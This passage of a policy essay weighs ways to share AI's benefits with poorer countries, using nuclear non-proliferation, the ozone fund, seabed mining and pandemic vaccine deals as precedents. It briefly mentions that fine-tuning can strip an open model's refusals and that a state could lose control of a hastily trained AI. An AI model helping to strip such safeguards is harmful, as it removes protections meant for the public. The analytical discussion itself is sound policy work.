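Fine-tuning also benefits recipients who distrust the developer. The Hindustan Times has raised the concern that Chinese models encode the aims of the Chinese state, because China's rules require it. A recipient with skilled engineers could train some of that out of an open model, using the same technique a criminal would use to remove the model's refusals. It couldn't do this with a closed model, Chinese or American.

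Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness instead of opening every model or none. Developers would release a model more openly only after a rigorous assessment showed that its risks were manageable. This is sensible partly because open-weight models vary so much. In July 2025, some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, were about 400 times larger than others. A small model that summarises medical notes probably doesn't need as much scrutiny as a model near the frontier.

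The proposal depends on developers following the same standard, and no such standard existed when Özcan and colleagues wrote. One company could judge a model too dangerous to publish while another published something similar after minimal testing. A treaty could set the standard, but a single state outside it with a capable developer could defeat its purpose. Delaying publication might help with some dangers. If security agencies used a model to repair software for a year before anyone published its weights, attackers would find fewer flaws. The same delay would do little against a model that helped people make pathogens, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities that quickly.

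### Windfall clauses and levies

Money avoids most of these dangers, and the recipient can spend it on something other than AI. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed raising it through a windfall clause. Under this clause, as Dennis and colleagues describe it, an AI company promises in advance to donate a meaningful part of any profits above a very high threshold, which could be a fraction of world output. A trust, an international body or a charity that specialises in cash transfers could distribute the money.

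Suppose a company promised to share 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output, which is about $1.2 trillion. If it made $1.5 trillion, it would owe $60 billion (20% of the extra $300 billion), or about $86 for each of the roughly 700 million people in extreme poverty. No company has ever earned close to $1.2 trillion in a year, so the promise costs little to make today and improves the company's reputation.

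A company's commitment to give away very large profits would become expensive once it made them. Shareholders might argue that directors have no right to give away so much of their money, and Dennis and colleagues think companies are more likely to pay if the commitment is legally binding from the start. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement that capped investors' returns and sent anything above the cap to a non-profit. By early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investors. Anthropic's legal form lets it weigh the public benefit against shareholders' interests but doesn't oblige it to give away profits, however large.

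A treaty levy would instead bind states. Each member would have to tax its AI companies at an agreed rate and pass on the proceeds, so a company couldn't opt out, and its competitors in other member states would pay too. The levy could also begin immediately. In *Algorithmic Value and Global Fiscal Coordination*, Kulkarni and Ajay favour taxation as the way to distribute AI's value more equitably, because they fear it will otherwise flow from the poorer countries that use AI to the few that create it.

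OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest AI companies whose revenue is regularly in the news, together have annualized revenue of about $135 billion. This total comes from *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026), which both relied on unnamed sources. Annualized revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so neither company has necessarily earned these amounts.

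| Annual revenue taxed | Proceeds of a 1% levy | Per person in extreme poverty |
|---|---|---|
| $135 billion (both reported run rates) | $1.35 billion | about $2 |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | about $14 |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | about $143 |

Two dollars a year is hardly worth handing out, since registering and paying each person would use up much of it. The same $1.35 billion could buy chips for about 43 national centres of the size described above, or connect many clinics to the internet. At $10 trillion, about a twelfth of world output today, the levy would start to matter to a family living on less than $3 a day. Giving everyone in extreme poverty an extra dollar a day would then require a levy of about 2.6%.

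Negotiators would have to choose between taxing revenue and taxing profit. A company with $70 billion in revenue and $75 billion in costs would owe $700 million under a 1% levy on revenue and nothing under a levy on profit. Taxing revenue raises money sooner, but it burdens companies that are losing money, and they may pass the cost on to customers. A clinic in Malawi could then pay part of a tax meant to help it. Exempting sales in low-income countries would prevent this and give up little revenue, because those countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT's traffic.

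Defining AI revenue would be harder. OpenAI sells little besides AI, but Microsoft sells office software with AI inside it and could claim that customers were paying for the software, not the AI. Companies could also move their sales to a country outside the treaty. Taxing sales where the customers live would prevent that, and countries that use AI could do it without American consent. But the United States might retaliate, since the Trump administration has already used tariffs to press the European Union to ease its digital rules, according to Business Standard.

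A person receiving a cash payment needs proof of identity and either a phone or a nearby agent who can pay it out. A government receiving money needs a budget office that outsiders trust. Money is hard to take back once it is spent, but a legislature can stop next year's payment, and a company can try to escape its windfall clause. Payments funded by shares in AI companies would depend less on yearly decisions.

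The table compares the options on cost, reversibility, misuse and independence. The misuse ratings are rough judgements.

| Option | Cost | Can the giver take it back? | Misuse risk | Recipient's independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips supplied outright | About $31 million per thousand, plus building, power and staff | Hardly, though it can refuse to replace them | High without inspection | High until the chips age |
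| Cloud credits | About $22 million a year per thousand chips in constant use | Yes, at once | Low, because the provider can check the work | Low |
| Pooled data centre | Similar to buying chips, divided among members | Only the host can seize it, but suppliers can refuse new chips | Moderate, with larger training runs but one site to inspect | Moderate, depending on how members allocate time |
| Subsidised API use | Small per user, growing with use | Yes, at once | Low for most uses | Low |
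| Restricted cyber models | Usage credits, vetting and help with repairs | Yes, at once | High if the wrong user gets in | Low |
| Open weights | Lost sales for the developer, computing costs for the recipient | No | High near the frontier, low for small models | High |
| Windfall clause | Nothing until profits pass the threshold | Future payments only | Very low | High over spending, none over AI |
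| Treaty levy | $1.35 billion a year at 1% of the two reported run rates | Future payments only | Very low | High over spending, none over AI |

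## Whether sharing a technology buys restraint or spreads danger

Since the 1950s, countries with nuclear expertise have helped others generate electricity and treat cancer on the understanding that they wouldn't build nuclear weapons. Most recipients never did, which supporters of a similar bargain on AI cite as evidence that sharing a technology can buy restraint. Opponents point out that some recipients used the help to build weapons.

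### The nuclear bargain

The Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American government study, concluded in 1946 that atomic weapons required the same industry and technology as the peaceful uses that could raise living standards. The United States tried to keep that technology secret, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing it instead, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. Governments would give uranium from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would put it to use in farming, medicine and power generation. The IAEA opened in 1957, but its stockpile stayed small. Suppliers mostly dealt with recipients directly, and the United States agreed to provide dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel or training.

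The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned this practice into a bargain. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a device before 1967, and three of its articles contain the main terms:

- Under Article II, every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.
- Article IV confirms that all members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and commits those that can to help spread it, with consideration for developing countries.
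- Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

Inspectors can check whether states are complying with Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and Article III obliges those states to let inspectors in. Articles IV and VI, which promise cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament, are as vague as the benefit clause in Miotti's draft AI treaty. Article IV also creates a danger, because the right to peaceful technology can cover plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, the two ways to make a bomb's explosive material. A member can legally build most of what it needs for a bomb and then withdraw from the treaty.

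The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and also helps countries use nuclear technology. Its technical cooperation programme, which members fund through voluntary contributions, provides equipment and training for projects in areas such as health, food and energy. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes that this kind of help gives countries an incentive to join, and suggests that an AI agreement could do the same by sharing safe applications. But the programme is also open to IAEA members that never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a country doesn't have to give up nuclear weapons to receive this help.

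India showed how the exchange could fail. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes but accepted no international inspections of the reactor. It separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in a device it exploded in May 1974, calling the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate Article II.

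The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. In 1978 the United States began requiring inspections of all of a customer country's nuclear facilities, including those the customer had built itself. The group adopted the same condition only in 1992, 18 years after the test.

### How often help led to bombs

A single case can't show how often sharing spreads danger, so several political scientists have looked for patterns across countries. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compiled more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they also faced security threats. The pattern held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists, and he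 concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". If the same were true of AI, donors couldn't avoid the danger by choosing the right kind of help.

In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article. Kroenig had already tested a much narrower definition of help in *Importing the Bomb* (2009). He counted only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with designing or building a weapon, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or help with enrichment or plutonium plants. Power reactors and research reactors didn't count. He identified 12 recipients, from China in 1958 to Libya and North Korea in 1997.

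Kroenig used a hazard model to estimate how sensitive help changed the chance that a country without the bomb would acquire it in a given year. His data covered 156 countries between 1945 and 2000. After he allowed for income, industry, rivalries, alliances and other differences, sensitive help made a country about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb.

Even at eight times the usual rate, a recipient's chance of acquiring the bomb would be around 1% a year, since nine countries acquired it in that period, about one for every 650 country-years (one country observed for one year). The estimate also rests on three recipients that acquired the bomb by 2000: China, Israel and Pakistan. The result held when Kroenig removed each in turn, but with so few cases the exact figure deserves little weight.

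The histories are more convincing. In 1958 Israel had little more than a national atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a plutonium plant, gave it a weapon design, and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967.

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examines the IAEA's own technical aid programme. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, describes it as one of several studies that link foreign help to weapons, in this case technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, from mining uranium to handling used fuel. Equipment for a cancer clinic is not fuel-cycle aid, so the finding is a better argument for restricting some projects than for ending the programme.

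Miller asked whether countries that produce nuclear power or are building power reactors are more likely to seek the bomb. He counted 28 countries that had such programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never sought the bomb. Only five countries had an energy programme before they started a weapons programme: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted the bomb.

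Miller also compared how often countries started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. Countries with a working power reactor did so in 0.17% of country-years, and those without one in 0.25%. When he also counted reactors under construction, the order reversed, with 0.51% for countries with reactors and 0.20% for the rest. These percentages come from about 15 weapons programmes, and the 0.51% is based on only four of them.

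Miller then ran nine regressions, most of which allowed for differences between countries such as wealth and alliances. None showed a statistically significant effect of energy programmes on whether countries sought nuclear weapons, and in seven of them energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of doing so. Miller acknowledges that an effect is hard to detect when both weapons programmes and energy programmes are so rare. In one regression, countries with energy programmes had 40% higher odds of seeking weapons, but industrial capacity multiplied the odds by seven, so it seems to matter much more.

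The studies conflict less than they appear to, because they define nuclear assistance differently. Kroenig's list of recipients excludes India. Miller counts India's power reactors but not the Canadian research reactor that produced the plutonium for its first nuclear test, while Fuhrmann's definition covers research reactors too. A government could accept Miller's finding about power reactors and still refuse to sell plutonium plants.

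### Why the danger stayed limited

Miller thinks reactors make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. A government with a nuclear energy programme usually has to accept inspections, and its purchases of equipment from foreign companies give intelligence agencies more chances to watch it. In the 1970s the United States partly or wholly blocked exports of enrichment or plutonium technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or secured stronger safeguards on them.

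Countries without a nuclear power programme can be harder to monitor. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that building a bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed, and was probably a few years from a basic weapon when the Gulf War interrupted its work.

Energy programmes also give suppliers something to withdraw. When Miller wrote, 31 countries produced nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so a government that sought the bomb risked losing the fuel for its power stations.

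Miller therefore suggests that the prediction that reactors would spread weapons was partly self-defeating, because people who believed it created the inspections and export rules that made it less likely to come true. His result is about sharing under controls, so it gives little support for sharing AI without them.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

In another 2009 article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann found that suppliers signed civilian nuclear agreements mainly for strategic reasons. A dangerous neighbour may both lead powerful friends to help a country and make that country want a bomb.

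Recipients select themselves too, because a government that wants a bomb has more reason to ask for help. An invented example shows how much this could distort the figures. Suppose 20 of 100 countries want a bomb and a quarter of them succeed, and that help makes no difference at all:

| | Received help | Built a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 20 countries that want a bomb | 16 | 4 of the 16 helped, 1 of the 4 not helped |
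| 80 countries that don't | 16 | none |

Of the 32 countries that received help, 12.5% built a bomb, compared with about 1.5% of the 68 that received none. Help therefore appears to make building a bomb more than eight times as likely, although it has no effect.

To deal with this, Kroenig repeated his analysis on only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, much like looking only at the 20 in the example. Those that received sensitive help were still more than four times as likely to succeed in any given year. He also used matching, as Poast did for alliance talks, and the estimated effect grew. But determination is hard to measure, and the most determined governments may both seek help hardest and work hardest without it.

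Pakistan started its weapons programme in January 1972, and Kroenig dates the first sensitive nuclear help it received to 1974, so that help can't have created Pakistan's ambition to build a bomb, though it probably made the ambition achievable. China later supplied a weapon design and enrichment technology, and its technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was working.

Selection can also hide the danger of sharing reactors. If suppliers give power reactors only to countries they trust, few recipients will build bombs even if reactors make bombs easier to build. Miller allowed for alliances and rivalries, but trust is as hard to measure as determination.

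### Whether the help bought restraint

These studies estimate the danger of sharing, but they don't test whether the promise in Article IV persuaded any country to give up weapons it would otherwise have built. Many members had no realistic prospect of a bomb, so the treaty gained little restraint from them. Others had nuclear-armed allies, and some governments may have wanted protection more than reactors. In Kroenig's main estimate, a defence pact with such an ally cut the chance of acquiring the bomb by more than 80%, though the evidence for this is weaker than for sensitive help.

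More specific bargains give better evidence that sharing technology can secure a promise. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* discusses American agreements that made civilian nuclear cooperation conditional on a promise not to make nuclear fuel. The United Arab Emirates accepted this condition in 2009, and Taiwan did so later. It closed both main routes to a bomb while still allowing power stations. But a country that never planned to make fuel would have lost little by agreeing.

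Iran made larger concessions, then began reversing them when the benefits stopped. After an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, IAEA inspectors found violations and the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran initially continued to comply, as the IAEA confirmed, but reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified.

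Supporters of a bargain can point to Iran's compliance between 2016 and 2018, and critics can point to the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal. The deal also rewarded Iran mainly with trade and unfrozen money, which could strengthen its government but didn't teach it to enrich uranium.

### How sharing changes a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) contains a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its system is safe.

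An unsafe system causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. If the system is safe, the winner receives 1 and every other team receives 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a leading team is 0.3 ahead of a laggard, and both have an enmity of 0.6. If the leader's care is 0.5, the laggard can overtake it only by reducing its own care to just under 0.2, which makes overtaking worth almost 0.2 to the laggard. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the laggard has no reason to overtake. If the leader took any more care, the laggard would do better by overtaking. The leader therefore sets its care at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

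When both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's care equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Sharing money makes defeat less painful and so reduces enmity. Sharing capability reduces the lead:

| What the leader shares | Lead | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Proceeds, which halve enmity | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0% |
| Capability, which halves the lead | 0.15 | 0.6 | 75% |
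| Both | 0.15 | 0.3 | 50% |

Sharing proceeds can even benefit the leader. If both teams could bind themselves to give the loser a tenth of the prize, the leader could raise its care to 0.675. Its expected return would rise from 0.5 to about 0.61, because the lower danger is worth more to it than the tenth it gives away. The laggard's expected return would rise from 0.2 to about 0.34.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The laggard has to believe it will be paid, as in the earlier example of a laggard paid to stay out. Enmity may also reflect a fear of domination that money can't remove. Finally, the teams in these results understand the danger perfectly, whereas a real government might reject even a generous offer and race because it thinks a disaster is very unlikely.

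Information can make a race more dangerous too. Suppose two teams have random capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader is often only slightly ahead and has to take less care to stay there, and the average chance of disaster rises to about 67%. This is a problem for a treaty, because inspections would show governments how close their rivals are. The model leaves out the other purpose of inspections, enforcing limits on what anyone may build.

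*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines risky technology races between states. Even sharing safety methods could make such races worse, because racers can use the extra safety to go faster. Suppose somebody publishes a method that halves the chance of disaster at every level of care. If the leader in the first example kept its care at 0.5, the danger would fall from 50% to 25%. But the laggard's gamble is now safer too, so the leader has to reduce its care to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the danger falls only to 35%.

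### When sharing capability can stop a race

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* considers sharing knowledge as a way to prevent dangerous races. A leader could offer its technology to a laggard that agrees to stop competing, and such a deal could work under some conditions.

If the laggard stopped, the leader could take full care, and the laggard would receive 0.4, twice what it gets from the race. But a careful leader is easy to overtake, so the laggard could cheat and win with a care of just under 0.7, for a payoff of almost 0.7. The leader has to offer technology valuable enough that the laggard prefers not to cheat, and the laggard has to lose that technology if inspectors catch it cheating.

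If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching cheating in time to stop it, the technology must be worth at least 0.3 of the prize to the laggard. If they have a 90% chance, about 0.03 is enough. Good inspections therefore let the leader offer much less. If the technology also helps the laggard to race, reducing the lead from 0.3 to 0.2, it has to be worth a third more in either case.

Sharing a technology, however valuable, cannot buy restraint if the laggard can keep it after getting caught, because it would have the same technology whether it cheated or not. Fuel for a power reactor fits the conditions well because it is useful for electricity, hard to turn into a bomb without an enrichment or plutonium plant, and easy to stop delivering. A plutonium plant meets only the condition of being useful.

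Access to an ordinary AI model through an API is the nearest equivalent to reactor fuel. Open weights for a near-frontier model and uninspected chips are closer to a plutonium plant.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can measure how close material is to being usable in a bomb. Fuel for most power reactors contains about 3 to 5% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while bombs typically need about 90%. This measure is imperfect, since a plant that enriches uranium to 5% can continue to 90%, and ordinary power reactors produce plutonium that could be used in weapons. AI has no comparable measure. Compute thresholds limit how much calculation goes into a model, but inspectors can't tell from them whether its users are repairing software or attacking it.

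AI is also much easier to copy. Iraq spent the 1980s trying several ways to enrich uranium and failed at most of them, because operating such plants takes skills that engineers learn largely by trial and error. Someone who obtains a model's weights can run it without that kind of experience. Dennis and colleagues note that software, including AI, tends to spread more easily than physical technology. This helps clinics, but for a treaty it means that a single leak or careless transfer could reach far more people than a reactor sale. Training the next model still takes chips and expertise, so a country that receives weights doesn't automatically become a competitor at the frontier.

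Governments have also had more control over nuclear exports than they have over AI. When Miller wrote, companies from five countries had built most of the world's power reactors, and all five countries belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. AI companies already sell to customers almost everywhere, and a government that promises restraint has to impose it on companies that may be worth trillions of dollars. Advanced chips are the exception, since governments could withhold them much as they can reactor fuel.

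The Non-Proliferation Treaty also required recipients to give up nuclear weapons, which they did not need to benefit from nuclear power. Japan, for example, can run nuclear power stations without warheads. A country that accepted a cap on AI training would give up some of the benefits of AI, such as a vaccine that only a larger model could find.

Finally, a bomb threatens other countries mainly when a government decides to build one, so nuclear suppliers could reduce the danger by choosing friendly customers. But some of the worst dangers of AI require no hostile decision. An ally that would never seek a nuclear weapon could still lose control of an AI system it had trained too hastily.

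## How earlier treaties with benefit clauses performed

Before accepting limits on AI in exchange for benefits, a poorer country has to judge whether richer countries will deliver them. Several agreements outside the nuclear field have promised poorer members money, technology or medicine. The Montreal Protocol's fund has paid out almost $4 billion. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, signed in 1982, has never had any seabed mining revenue to share.

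### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals ("Article 5 countries") ten extra years to comply. The original text offered them no dedicated funding, and China and India stayed out. Both expected hundreds of millions of homes to get refrigerators, and if those had used CFCs, the added CFCs would have offset much of the rich countries' cuts.

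In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

*Article 10*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, requires rich members to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of the Article 5 countries' compliance. An incremental cost is the extra cost of obeying the treaty. If a factory spends $3 million on equipment that avoids CFCs and would otherwise have spent $2 million, the incremental cost is $1 million. This money must be additional to existing aid, and rich members split the bill according to the UN's scale of assessments, which depends mainly on national income.

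Neither group can outvote the other. In 2025 the fund's Executive Committee had seven members from Article 5 countries, including China, Lesotho and Togo, and seven from other countries, including the United States and Japan. If the full membership can't reach consensus on funding, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. *Financing environmental policies in the South*, an analysis of the fund, calls this equality "an almost revolutionary precedent" in relations between rich and poor countries. According to a 2026 meeting report from the Ozone Secretariat, a dispute over a seat on a different committee threatened to force the first vote in the protocol's history.

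Article 5 also protects poorer members if the promised money and technology don't arrive. It says that their capacity to comply "will depend upon" this help. A country that has taken all practicable steps but still can't comply for lack of help may notify the Secretariat. The other members then can't start proceedings against it until they have met to consider its case.

The Montreal Protocol's commitment to transfer technology was weaker than its commitment to provide money. *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change* quotes Article 10A, which calls for the transfer of the "best available, environmentally safe substitutes" on fair terms. But private companies owned many of the patents and could set the price. In the 1990s, one reportedly asked Indian producers to pay $25 million for the technology to make a substitute, far more than the producers thought it was worth.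 The fund could help with such expenses because royalties, patents and designs can count as incremental costs.

According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, by 2025 countries had pledged $5.14 billion and the fund had disbursed $3.90 billion, or 76%. Much of the gap is money for projects that take years to finish. The fund says it helped end the use of CFCs in Article 5 countries, and scientists can check part of that claim by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, later traced much of it to eastern China, and then saw emissions fall again.

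### What "agreed incremental costs" took to agree

Countries extended the protocol in 2016 to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. They asked the committee to write cost guidelines within two years. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025), the committee agreed on them in December 2024 but left some questions for later meetings.

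The guidelines cap what the fund will pay for each kilogram of HFCs that a factory stops using. The cap is $13.76 for household refrigerators, so a factory that used 100 tonnes a year could receive up to about $1.4 million. Producers of the chemicals can claim lost profits and compensation for displaced workers. The guidelines exclude capacity added after a cut-off date (the start of 2020 for one group of countries and 2024 for the other) to discourage anyone from building a plant in order to be paid for converting it. A country must also report how it spent one instalment when it asks for the next.

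The money has mostly gone to countries that use a lot of these chemicals. Of the $4.49 billion the fund had approved, countries with low consumption received $350 million, less than 8%. This split makes sense because the fund pays for conversions and was never meant to help the poorest countries most. A country with no refrigerator factories, for example, has none to convert.

The assessment scale sets each contributor's share of the cost but not the total, which members renegotiate every three years. For 2027 to 2029, the protocol's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported during the talks. In November 2026 members settled on $695 million, made up of $360 million in new money and $335 million in unspent funds, according to the Ozone Secretariat (2026). The total is 41% to 57% of the estimated need,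 and 28% less than the Multilateral Fund's budget for the previous three years. The Secretariat calls the package adequate, but Suárez (2026), in *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares*, reports that many delegates disagreed.

Even so, no other benefit clause described here has delivered as much. Rich countries paid little compared with what they gained. An American government estimate from the late 1980s put the country's benefits from the protocol, mostly avoided deaths from skin cancer, at more than a hundred times its costs. The chemical industry was developing substitutes and could profit from selling them. China and India could have undone the gains by staying out. The protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so money wasn't the only reason to join, and nobody can say exactly how many countries would have signed without the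 money.

### The seabed and the clause that vanished

In the 1970s many governments expected companies to make fortunes by collecting lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese from the deep ocean floor. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 declared that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its minerals were "the common heritage of mankind". An International Seabed Authority would license mining and share the revenue. A public company called the Enterprise would also mine on behalf of all members. Any private company seeking a licence had to propose an area big enough for two mines and let the Authority reserve half of it for the Enterprise or developing countries.

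If the Enterprise couldn't buy suitable mining technology on the open market, licensed companies had to provide theirs on "fair and reasonable commercial terms". Developing countries mining a reserved site had the same right to this technology. Members had to finance the Enterprise's first mine in shares based on the UN budget scale, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. Each member had one vote in the Authority's Assembly, which gave developing countries a majority.

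On paper this was stronger than anything in the Montreal Protocol, but the countries whose companies could mine the seabed rejected it. President Reagan objected to the compulsory transfer, among other things, and the United States didn't sign. Neither did Britain or West Germany. Several industrial countries passed laws to license their own companies instead. By late 1993 the convention had enough ratifications to enter into force, almost all of them from developing countries, which would have had to pay for the Authority mostly by themselves.

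A 1994 agreement rewrote the seabed rules to bring in the industrial states. Under it, the technology clause "shall not apply", and developing countries were to seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. Members no longer had to finance the first mine. Groups in the Authority's Council, such as the largest consumers and the largest investors, gained the power to block decisions, and the agreement guaranteed a seat for the world's largest economy. Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined. The United States signed the agreement but has never ratified it, so its seat has stayed empty.

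By 2025 the Authority had approved no commercial mines, the Enterprise had never mined anything, and there were no royalties to distribute. In April of that year President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, outside the Authority. Part of the original bargain survives, since Nauru and Tonga have sponsored subsidiaries of a Canadian company to explore reserved sites.

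The failure has two explanations, and the historical record isn't enough to fully separate them. Seabed mining turned out to be far less profitable than governments had expected, so even the 1982 terms might have delivered nothing. But the terms collapsed before anyone could test them, because poorer countries had nothing the mining states needed. Their votes gave them control of an institution that the countries with the ships and engineers could ignore.

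### Flu viruses for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the World Health Organization (WHO). It had learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian sample to develop a vaccine, which Indonesians would probably struggle to afford. WHO's laboratories needed samples to track the virus, and companies needed them to keep vaccines up to date, so Indonesia's refusal hindered both efforts.

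WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework by consensus in 2011, after four years of talks. It isn't a treaty, but companies sign binding contracts with WHO to receive virus samples. A vaccine maker chooses two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as doses are produced, or reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the laboratory network also pay half of its running costs, and their combined share is set at $28 million a year.

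By WHO's count, the contracts cover more than 400 million doses of vaccine for a future pandemic. Companies have paid most of the annual contribution, though some paid late. None of the vaccine has been delivered, because no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011. During the 2009 pandemic, before the framework existed, WHO delivered 78 million doses to 77 countries, many of them after the worst had passed.

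### COVAX

COVAX was the main international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines. Gavi, WHO and the vaccine research coalition CEPI set it up in 2020 to buy doses jointly for rich and poor countries. No treaty obliged anyone to contribute, so governments and charities gave what they chose. Gavi's board oversaw the buying, and recipient governments hold only some of its seats.

COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered a little over 900 million. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by then. COVAX fell short partly because its money came late. It had raised only about $2.4 billion for poorer countries by the end of 2020, when rich governments had already ordered billions of doses for themselves. It had raised around $10 billion by the middle of 2021, but by then there was little to buy. In March 2021, India had held back vaccine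 exports to deal with its own outbreak, including those from COVAX's largest supplier, the Serum Institute of India.

Rich countries had a selfish reason to donate vaccines, since a virus that spreads abroad can mutate and return, but they had a stronger reason to vaccinate their own voters first. COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, two years after its target date. India's export halt also shows the risk of relying on other developing countries, since India's government put its own citizens first, much as the US and British governments did.

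### The missing annex of the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to avoid a repeat. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, quotes its central benefit clause in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*. Drug companies that take part would aim to offer WHO a fifth of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic emergency, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices.

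But members left the details, including who counts as a participating manufacturer, to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). Countries cannot sign and ratify the agreement until the annex is final (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). Members missed their deadline of May 2026. In September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026), and on 13 November another two weeks of talks ended without a text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports "significant progress" and three more sessions between January and March.

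The hardest dispute is over what users must sign to get pathogen data. *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* (Hindustan Times) reports that developed countries want anonymous access to genetic sequences, and argues that this would make benefit sharing impossible to enforce because nobody could tell which company had used what. The African countries propose a "federated model" in which countries or regions would keep the samples and data, and a manufacturer would have to accept a data agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them. Algeria's delegate dismisses the alternative as "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

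Indonesia's 2007 tactic of withholding virus samples would work less well today. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days without receiving a sample. Once one country publishes a sequence, every company has it. Pakistan argues, Cullinan reports, that a sequence being available somewhere isn't the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. That distinction may matter to a company worried about lawsuits or about getting the next sample, but it gives a country less leverage than holding the only samples.

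Tying signature to the annex preserves what leverage poorer countries have. They can't be required to share pathogens while the benefits wait for a later protocol, which was the danger in signing AI limits first. But it has also delayed the pandemic agreement, which still binds no country 18 months after adoption. Once it opens for signature, it will still need 60 ratifications, and the United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, has left WHO.

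### Payment for plants and genes

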